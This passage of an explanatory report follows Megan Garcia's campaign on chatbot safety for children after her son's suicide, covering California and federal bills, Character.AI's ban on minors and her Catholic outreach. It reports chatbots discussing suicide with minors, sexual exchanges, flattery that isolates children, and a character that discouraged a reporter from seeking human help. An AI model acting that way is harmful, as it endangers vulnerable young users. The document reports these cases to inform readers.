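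The law requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and to publish details of the protocol online. When an operator knows a user is a minor, *CA SB243*, the enacted text on LegiScan, also requires it to tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they made crisis referrals. According to the National Law Review, anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

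When Newsom signed the bill, Garcia said that companion chatbots would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide. That was too hopeful, because the law requires companies to have a protocol, which can fail. Its extra protections for children apply only when a company knows that a user is a child, and the law does not require companies to check.

Before the bill became law, legislators also removed the part closest to Garcia's argument about design. An earlier version, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, would have barred operators from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and from encouraging greater engagement.

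#### AB 1064 and Adam's Law

Garcia testified on 29 April for AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or sexual exchanges. CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, led a coalition that asked Newsom to veto it, arguing that its definitions were vague and its standards for what a company should know about its users were unreasonable.

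Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in the same round of decisions in which he signed SB 243. His veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature analysis, said the bill might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether, and that adolescents had to learn to use AI safely. His fear was reasonable, since a language model can produce almost any sentence and few companies could promise that theirs would never produce a harmful one. Someone who shared the view Garcia gave Britt would answer that a company unable to make that promise should not offer the product to children. *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), from the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blames the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by the industry.

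Much of AB 1064 returned the following year in SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote it, and Newsom signed it in September 2026. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, says the law requires operators to use the age brackets from AB 1043, assess risks before releasing a companion chatbot, and submit to independent audits. Operators must also alert a parent to a credible threat of imminent self-harm. They can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against sexual material, romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from family and friends. Only a parent can lift the default limits on a child's time with the chatbot and on its memory of past conversations.

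Adam's Law covers several of the features Garcia listed for the Senate, including flattery and memory, and comes much closer to her requests than SB 243 did, though it does not keep minors off chatbots. The announcement quotes Raine's parents and does not mention Garcia, so there is little reason to credit her directly with the terms of Adam's Law.

OpenAI supported the law and, according to CalMatters, said the measure combines strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies have also sought wording in state chatbot bills that would exempt some of their key products.

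### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 28 October 2025, is the federal bill closest to the ban Garcia described to Britt. Garcia supports it and spoke at a news conference on AI that day. The bill would ban AI companions for anyone under 18 and require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human and has no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves. The bill is narrower than the ban she described because teenagers could still use other chatbots.

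The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 on 30 April 2026. Fox News reported that Garcia and other parents testified that day and that their testimony drove the vote. But Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), says only that parents watched, and the words Fox attributes to Garcia appear in her written statement from September 2025. She probably influenced the senators months earlier, along with the Raines and Jane Doe, whom Fox names as Mandi Furniss.

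Civil liberties and privacy groups think the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Raine's testimony had exposed the same difficulty in defining a companion. A narrow definition would leave out general assistants that children come to treat as friends, while a broad one could take homework tools away from them. Hawley wanted an immediate vote by the full Senate and threatened to force one if Republican leader John Thune did not schedule it.

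The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill since. The House passed its own package of child safety measures on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) pointed to differences with the Senate's versions. In August a Senate committee advanced four other proposals, some of them on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The GUARD Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

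## Her public campaign outside legislatures

Garcia spoke to the press for more than five months before she first testified to a legislature. The New York Times broke the news of her lawsuit in October 2024, and by the end of November she had also given interviews to CNN, CBS and People. At first she mainly wanted parents to know that Character.AI existed. She told CNN that Character.AI's designers had released it without proper safety measures or testing and had built it to keep children addicted (Duffy, *‘There are no guardrails.’ This mom believes an AI chatbot is responsible*). She wished the company did not allow children to use it at all.

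### Her advice to parents

In her early interviews, Garcia described what she had noticed in her son but misread, and she gave few instructions. She told CBS News that he had withdrawn from other people, lost interest in sport and no longer wanted to fish or hike on family holidays. When she asked who he was talking to on his phone, he said it was just an AI bot. She told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that she "felt relieved" because she took it for one of his games.

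Greenfield (2024), in *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old’s suicide, mom’s lawsuit alleges*, paired Garcia's story with warning signs from a Common Sense Media guide for parents, including preferring the chatbot to friends, distress at losing access to it, and falling grades. Torney, the guide's lead author, added that parents have reason to ask more when a child mentions talking to a chatbot, and should not assume it is safer because it is not a person. This is probably the most useful lesson in Garcia's account. Many teenagers withdraw or drop a sport for reasons unrelated to AI, but her son had told her about the chatbot, and neither she nor most other parents in 2023 knew what that could mean.

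Character.AI responded in the press as well as in court. On the day Garcia's lawyers filed the suit, the company announced better detection of conversations that broke its rules, a clearer disclaimer, a notice after an hour's use, and changes to its model for users under 18. Garcia called the changes "too little, too late". Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, disputed part of her account. He told CBS that users could edit a character's replies, and that in this case the user had written the most sexually graphic ones himself, a claim no court tested. He also said that the app was then the same for users of every age, which was one of Garcia's main complaints.

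Journalists soon began testing the app. Laurie Segall, who runs a media company that covers AI, told CBS that her team had not seen the self-harm resource that Character.AI said it had added. Harrison Dupré recalls that shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged a reporter from seeking human help. Because these findings were independent of Garcia's account and her son's conversations, they strengthened her case that the problem went beyond one family.

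### The chatbots that imitated her son

On 19 March 2025, Garcia discovered that Character.AI was hosting a chatbot based on her son. With a simple search of the app, her lawyers found several more with his name and photograph. They said the chatbots tried to imitate his personality and one offered calls in his voice. Nolan (2025) reviewed the accounts and some of their messages for Fortune in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide*.

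The lawyers notified Character.AI and gave Fortune a statement. The company acknowledged that the chatbots violated its terms of service and took them down. When Fortune published its story, three were gone, and a fourth still appeared in the app but no longer worked. The company said users created hundreds of thousands of characters every day and that it was expanding a blocklist meant to prevent characters of this kind.

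Those numbers explain how a single character could escape notice, but not why the company had failed to block the name of a boy whose death had been the subject of a widely reported lawsuit for five months. The company had also had a warning from a BBC report in October 2024 that Character.AI hosted imitations of two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Garcia's lawyers accused the company of turning "a blind eye" to such chatbots to attract users. They offered Fortune no evidence of that motive, and poor moderation is a simpler explanation.

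### The end of open-ended chats for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. It had spent the previous year adding smaller protections, including a tool that gave parents some information about their children's use. It planned to enforce the rule by combining its own age assurance model with outside tools. Anyone whose age remained in doubt would have to verify it through Persona, an identity-checking service, according to NBC News' *Mom who sued Character.AI over son's suicide*.

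Character.AI presented the decision as a matter of teenagers' safety. In a statement quoted by Giella, it called the measures "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects "more conservative than our peers", and said it believed they were right. The company was going further than the makers of general assistants, which still admitted teenagers, but at least one direct competitor already had a stricter rule. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the companion app Replika, said her company had always prohibited users under 18 because "we can't be experimenting" with children.

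The day after the announcement, Garcia told NBC that the change came "about three years too late". The app had opened to the public about three years earlier, so she was in effect saying that it should never have admitted minors. She also doubted that the company had acted purely out of good citizenship. She reasoned that a company with that motive would never have offered chatbots to children.

She sounded more hopeful two weeks later in Rome, in a National Catholic Register interview that Clerical Whispers reposted as *Pope Leo XIV Meets Catholic Mother Who Lost Son to AI Chatbot* (2025). She said the ban would save "millions of children" and that other companies might follow. "Millions" is consistent with the states' later count of minors' accounts, but how many of those children were in danger is unknown.

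Garcia had two reservations about the ban. She wanted proof that Character.AI could tell users' ages accurately, and she wanted to know what it was doing with the data it had already collected from minors. A spokesperson told NBC that the company did not sell users' text or voice data. Garcia was right to ask about the data, given the bankruptcy sale a year later. According to Giella, the states objected that the sale's proposed terms would not require a buyer to honour users' requests to delete their data.

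#### Who deserves the credit

Bergman, Garcia's lawyer, told NBC that the ban "never would have happened" if she and the parents who followed her had not come forward. He had reason to praise his own clients, and the company was by then under pressure from several sources. Two Texas families had sued it over harm to children aged 11 and 17. In September 2025, Bergman's centre filed three more suits against it, and the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into chatbot companies. Newsom signed SB 243 in October, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act the day before Character.AI announced the ban.

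Garcia's lawsuit came before all of these and probably encouraged some of them. She therefore has a stronger claim to credit for the ban than any other individual parent, but the events came too close together to tell which persuaded the company.

Her hope that other companies would follow has come only partly true. In August 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts conversations about suicide, self-harm and romance, according to TIME. The restriction on romance resembles one of Garcia's requests to the Senate. But OpenAI still let teenagers use its chatbot, which Garcia had told the senators she didn't want. OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from Adam Raine's parents.

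### The Blessed Mother Family Foundation

Garcia founded the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, which raises awareness of the possible dangers of AI chatbots, according to the ABA Journal. Its founding date does not appear to be public, but her speaker's biography for the Aspen Ideas festival mentioned it in the summer of 2025.

The foundation's activities are hard to separate from Garcia's own, and on the public evidence it mainly supports her speaking and advocacy. Journalists describe her talks and interviews in some detail but say almost nothing about programmes, staff or publications. The foundation's name also varies: Elhabbal (2026), in *Mother turns grief into national AI‑safety campaign for Catholic families*, calls Garcia the chair of the "Blessed Mother Mary Foundation", presumably the same organisation.

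### Her faith and the Catholic Church

CNN's and CBS's reports of their 2024 interviews with Garcia do not mention religion, but by mid-2025 it was central to how she explained her work. In her Crisis Magazine essay *A Grieving Mother’s Call to Action* (2025), she wrote that she was a lapsed Catholic when she contacted Father Michael Baggot, an American priest and bioethics scholar in Rome who studies AI companions. She wanted his research and the Church's view of the technology. He also became her spiritual guide, and she credited him with helping her find a "newfound purpose" in warning parents and demanding accountability from AI companies.

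In her essay, Garcia also adopted Baggot's idea of an "intimacy economy". He argues that social media created an "attention economy", in which companies profit from people's time, and that AI is now creating an intimacy economy, in which they profit from people's most private thoughts and feelings. Three months later, she made a similar argument to the Senate about the companies' motives.

Garcia had begun investigating Character.AI before she returned to the Church, and she says she searched for Baggot while pursuing her lawsuit, so her faith seems to have sustained the campaign more than it started it. Her faith has also shaped how she talks about her opponents. She told the Register that she prayed by name for the leaders of AI companies to undergo a conversion and "start building products that can help children instead of hurt them". This is milder than her language in the lawsuit, and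 it does not rule out AI products for children.

Garcia also reached a new audience through Catholic organisations. In the Crisis essay, she called on Catholics "from the Vatican to the parishes" to match their words about AI with action, and within five months she was making her case in Rome.

#### The Builders AI Forum

In early November 2025, Garcia spoke at the Builders AI Forum, a two-day conference at the Pontifical Gregorian University. It brought together Catholic ethicists, teachers, health workers and technologists from more than 160 organisations. Longbeard, which makes the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI, sponsored the event, and young entrepreneurs pitched AI tools to investors on the sidelines. Her audience therefore included people who build such products and might be willing to build them differently.

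Jose J. Pacheco, who co-directs a manufacturing and design programme at MIT, nearly broke down as he recounted Garcia's story to other participants, according to Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV calls on Catholics to lead in ethical AI development* (2025). He said it showed how much responsibility they had. Pope Leo XIV had sent the forum a message saying that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity", a broader form of Garcia's argument about design. The report of the forum mentions no commitments by developers to change their products.

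#### The Vatican conference and Pope Leo

Garcia attended a second event the following week, a conference called "The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". 9Colonne's *Pope Leo XIV calls for stronger protection of minors* lists her among the participants. The Italian children's helpline Telefono Azzurro organised the conference with its research foundation, and the pope received the participants at the Vatican on 13 November. Elhabbal's article includes a photograph of Garcia with the pope dated 19 November, but the audience was six days earlier.

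Leo told the group that AI algorithms could easily manipulate children, and he asked governments to update their data protection laws and set ethical standards for AI. He also said that rules would not work without daily effort from parents and teachers who understood the risks themselves, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope calls for greater vigilance over children's access to AI* (2025).

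Garcia told the Register that she had controlled the passcodes on her son's phone, checked it regularly and talked to him about predators. But she did not know what an AI companion was. Her experience supports the pope's call to educate parents and shows why she does not think parents can manage the problem alone.

Garcia spoke briefly with Leo and asked him to pray for her son. She told the Register that the meeting was "overwhelming in a beautiful way" and that his attention to AI encouraged her.

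### Honours

TIME included Garcia in its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, a year before it listed her lawyer, Jain. She has also appeared on Business Insider's AI Power List.

In December 2025 the Algorithmic Justice League (2025), which campaigns against harm from AI, named her the first winner of its Global AI Justice Award. The $5,000 award is for someone harmed by an AI system who then acted to protect others. The organisation cited her work raising awareness of companion chatbots among parents, policymakers and technologists, and mentioned her legal background as one source of her advocacy. Its founder, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, had seen her at the Vatican conference. The organisation planned to present the award on 16 December, but the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini Concludes Global ‘Coded Bias’ World Tour* (2026) dates the ceremony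 to 27 February 2026.

### Since the settlement

Garcia has kept campaigning since she settled with Character.AI and Google in January 2026. In July, she and her son's father appeared in CBN News' *AI Warning* (2026), which the Christian broadcaster presented as a family's message to parents. The Diocese of Nashville then announced that she would give a talk called "Catholic Family's Guide to AI Safety" at one of its schools on 17 September. The diocese said she would cover the growing dangers of AI, the risks of chatbots and ways to protect children at home.

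She does not appear to have changed her position. She now talks about chatbots in general rather than the single app she warned CNN's audience about in 2024, but that shift was already clear in her Senate testimony, before the settlement. The Nashville talk suggests that she now gives parents more practical advice than she did in her first interviews. The settlement terms are secret, so the public does not know whether they limit what she can say about Character.AI.
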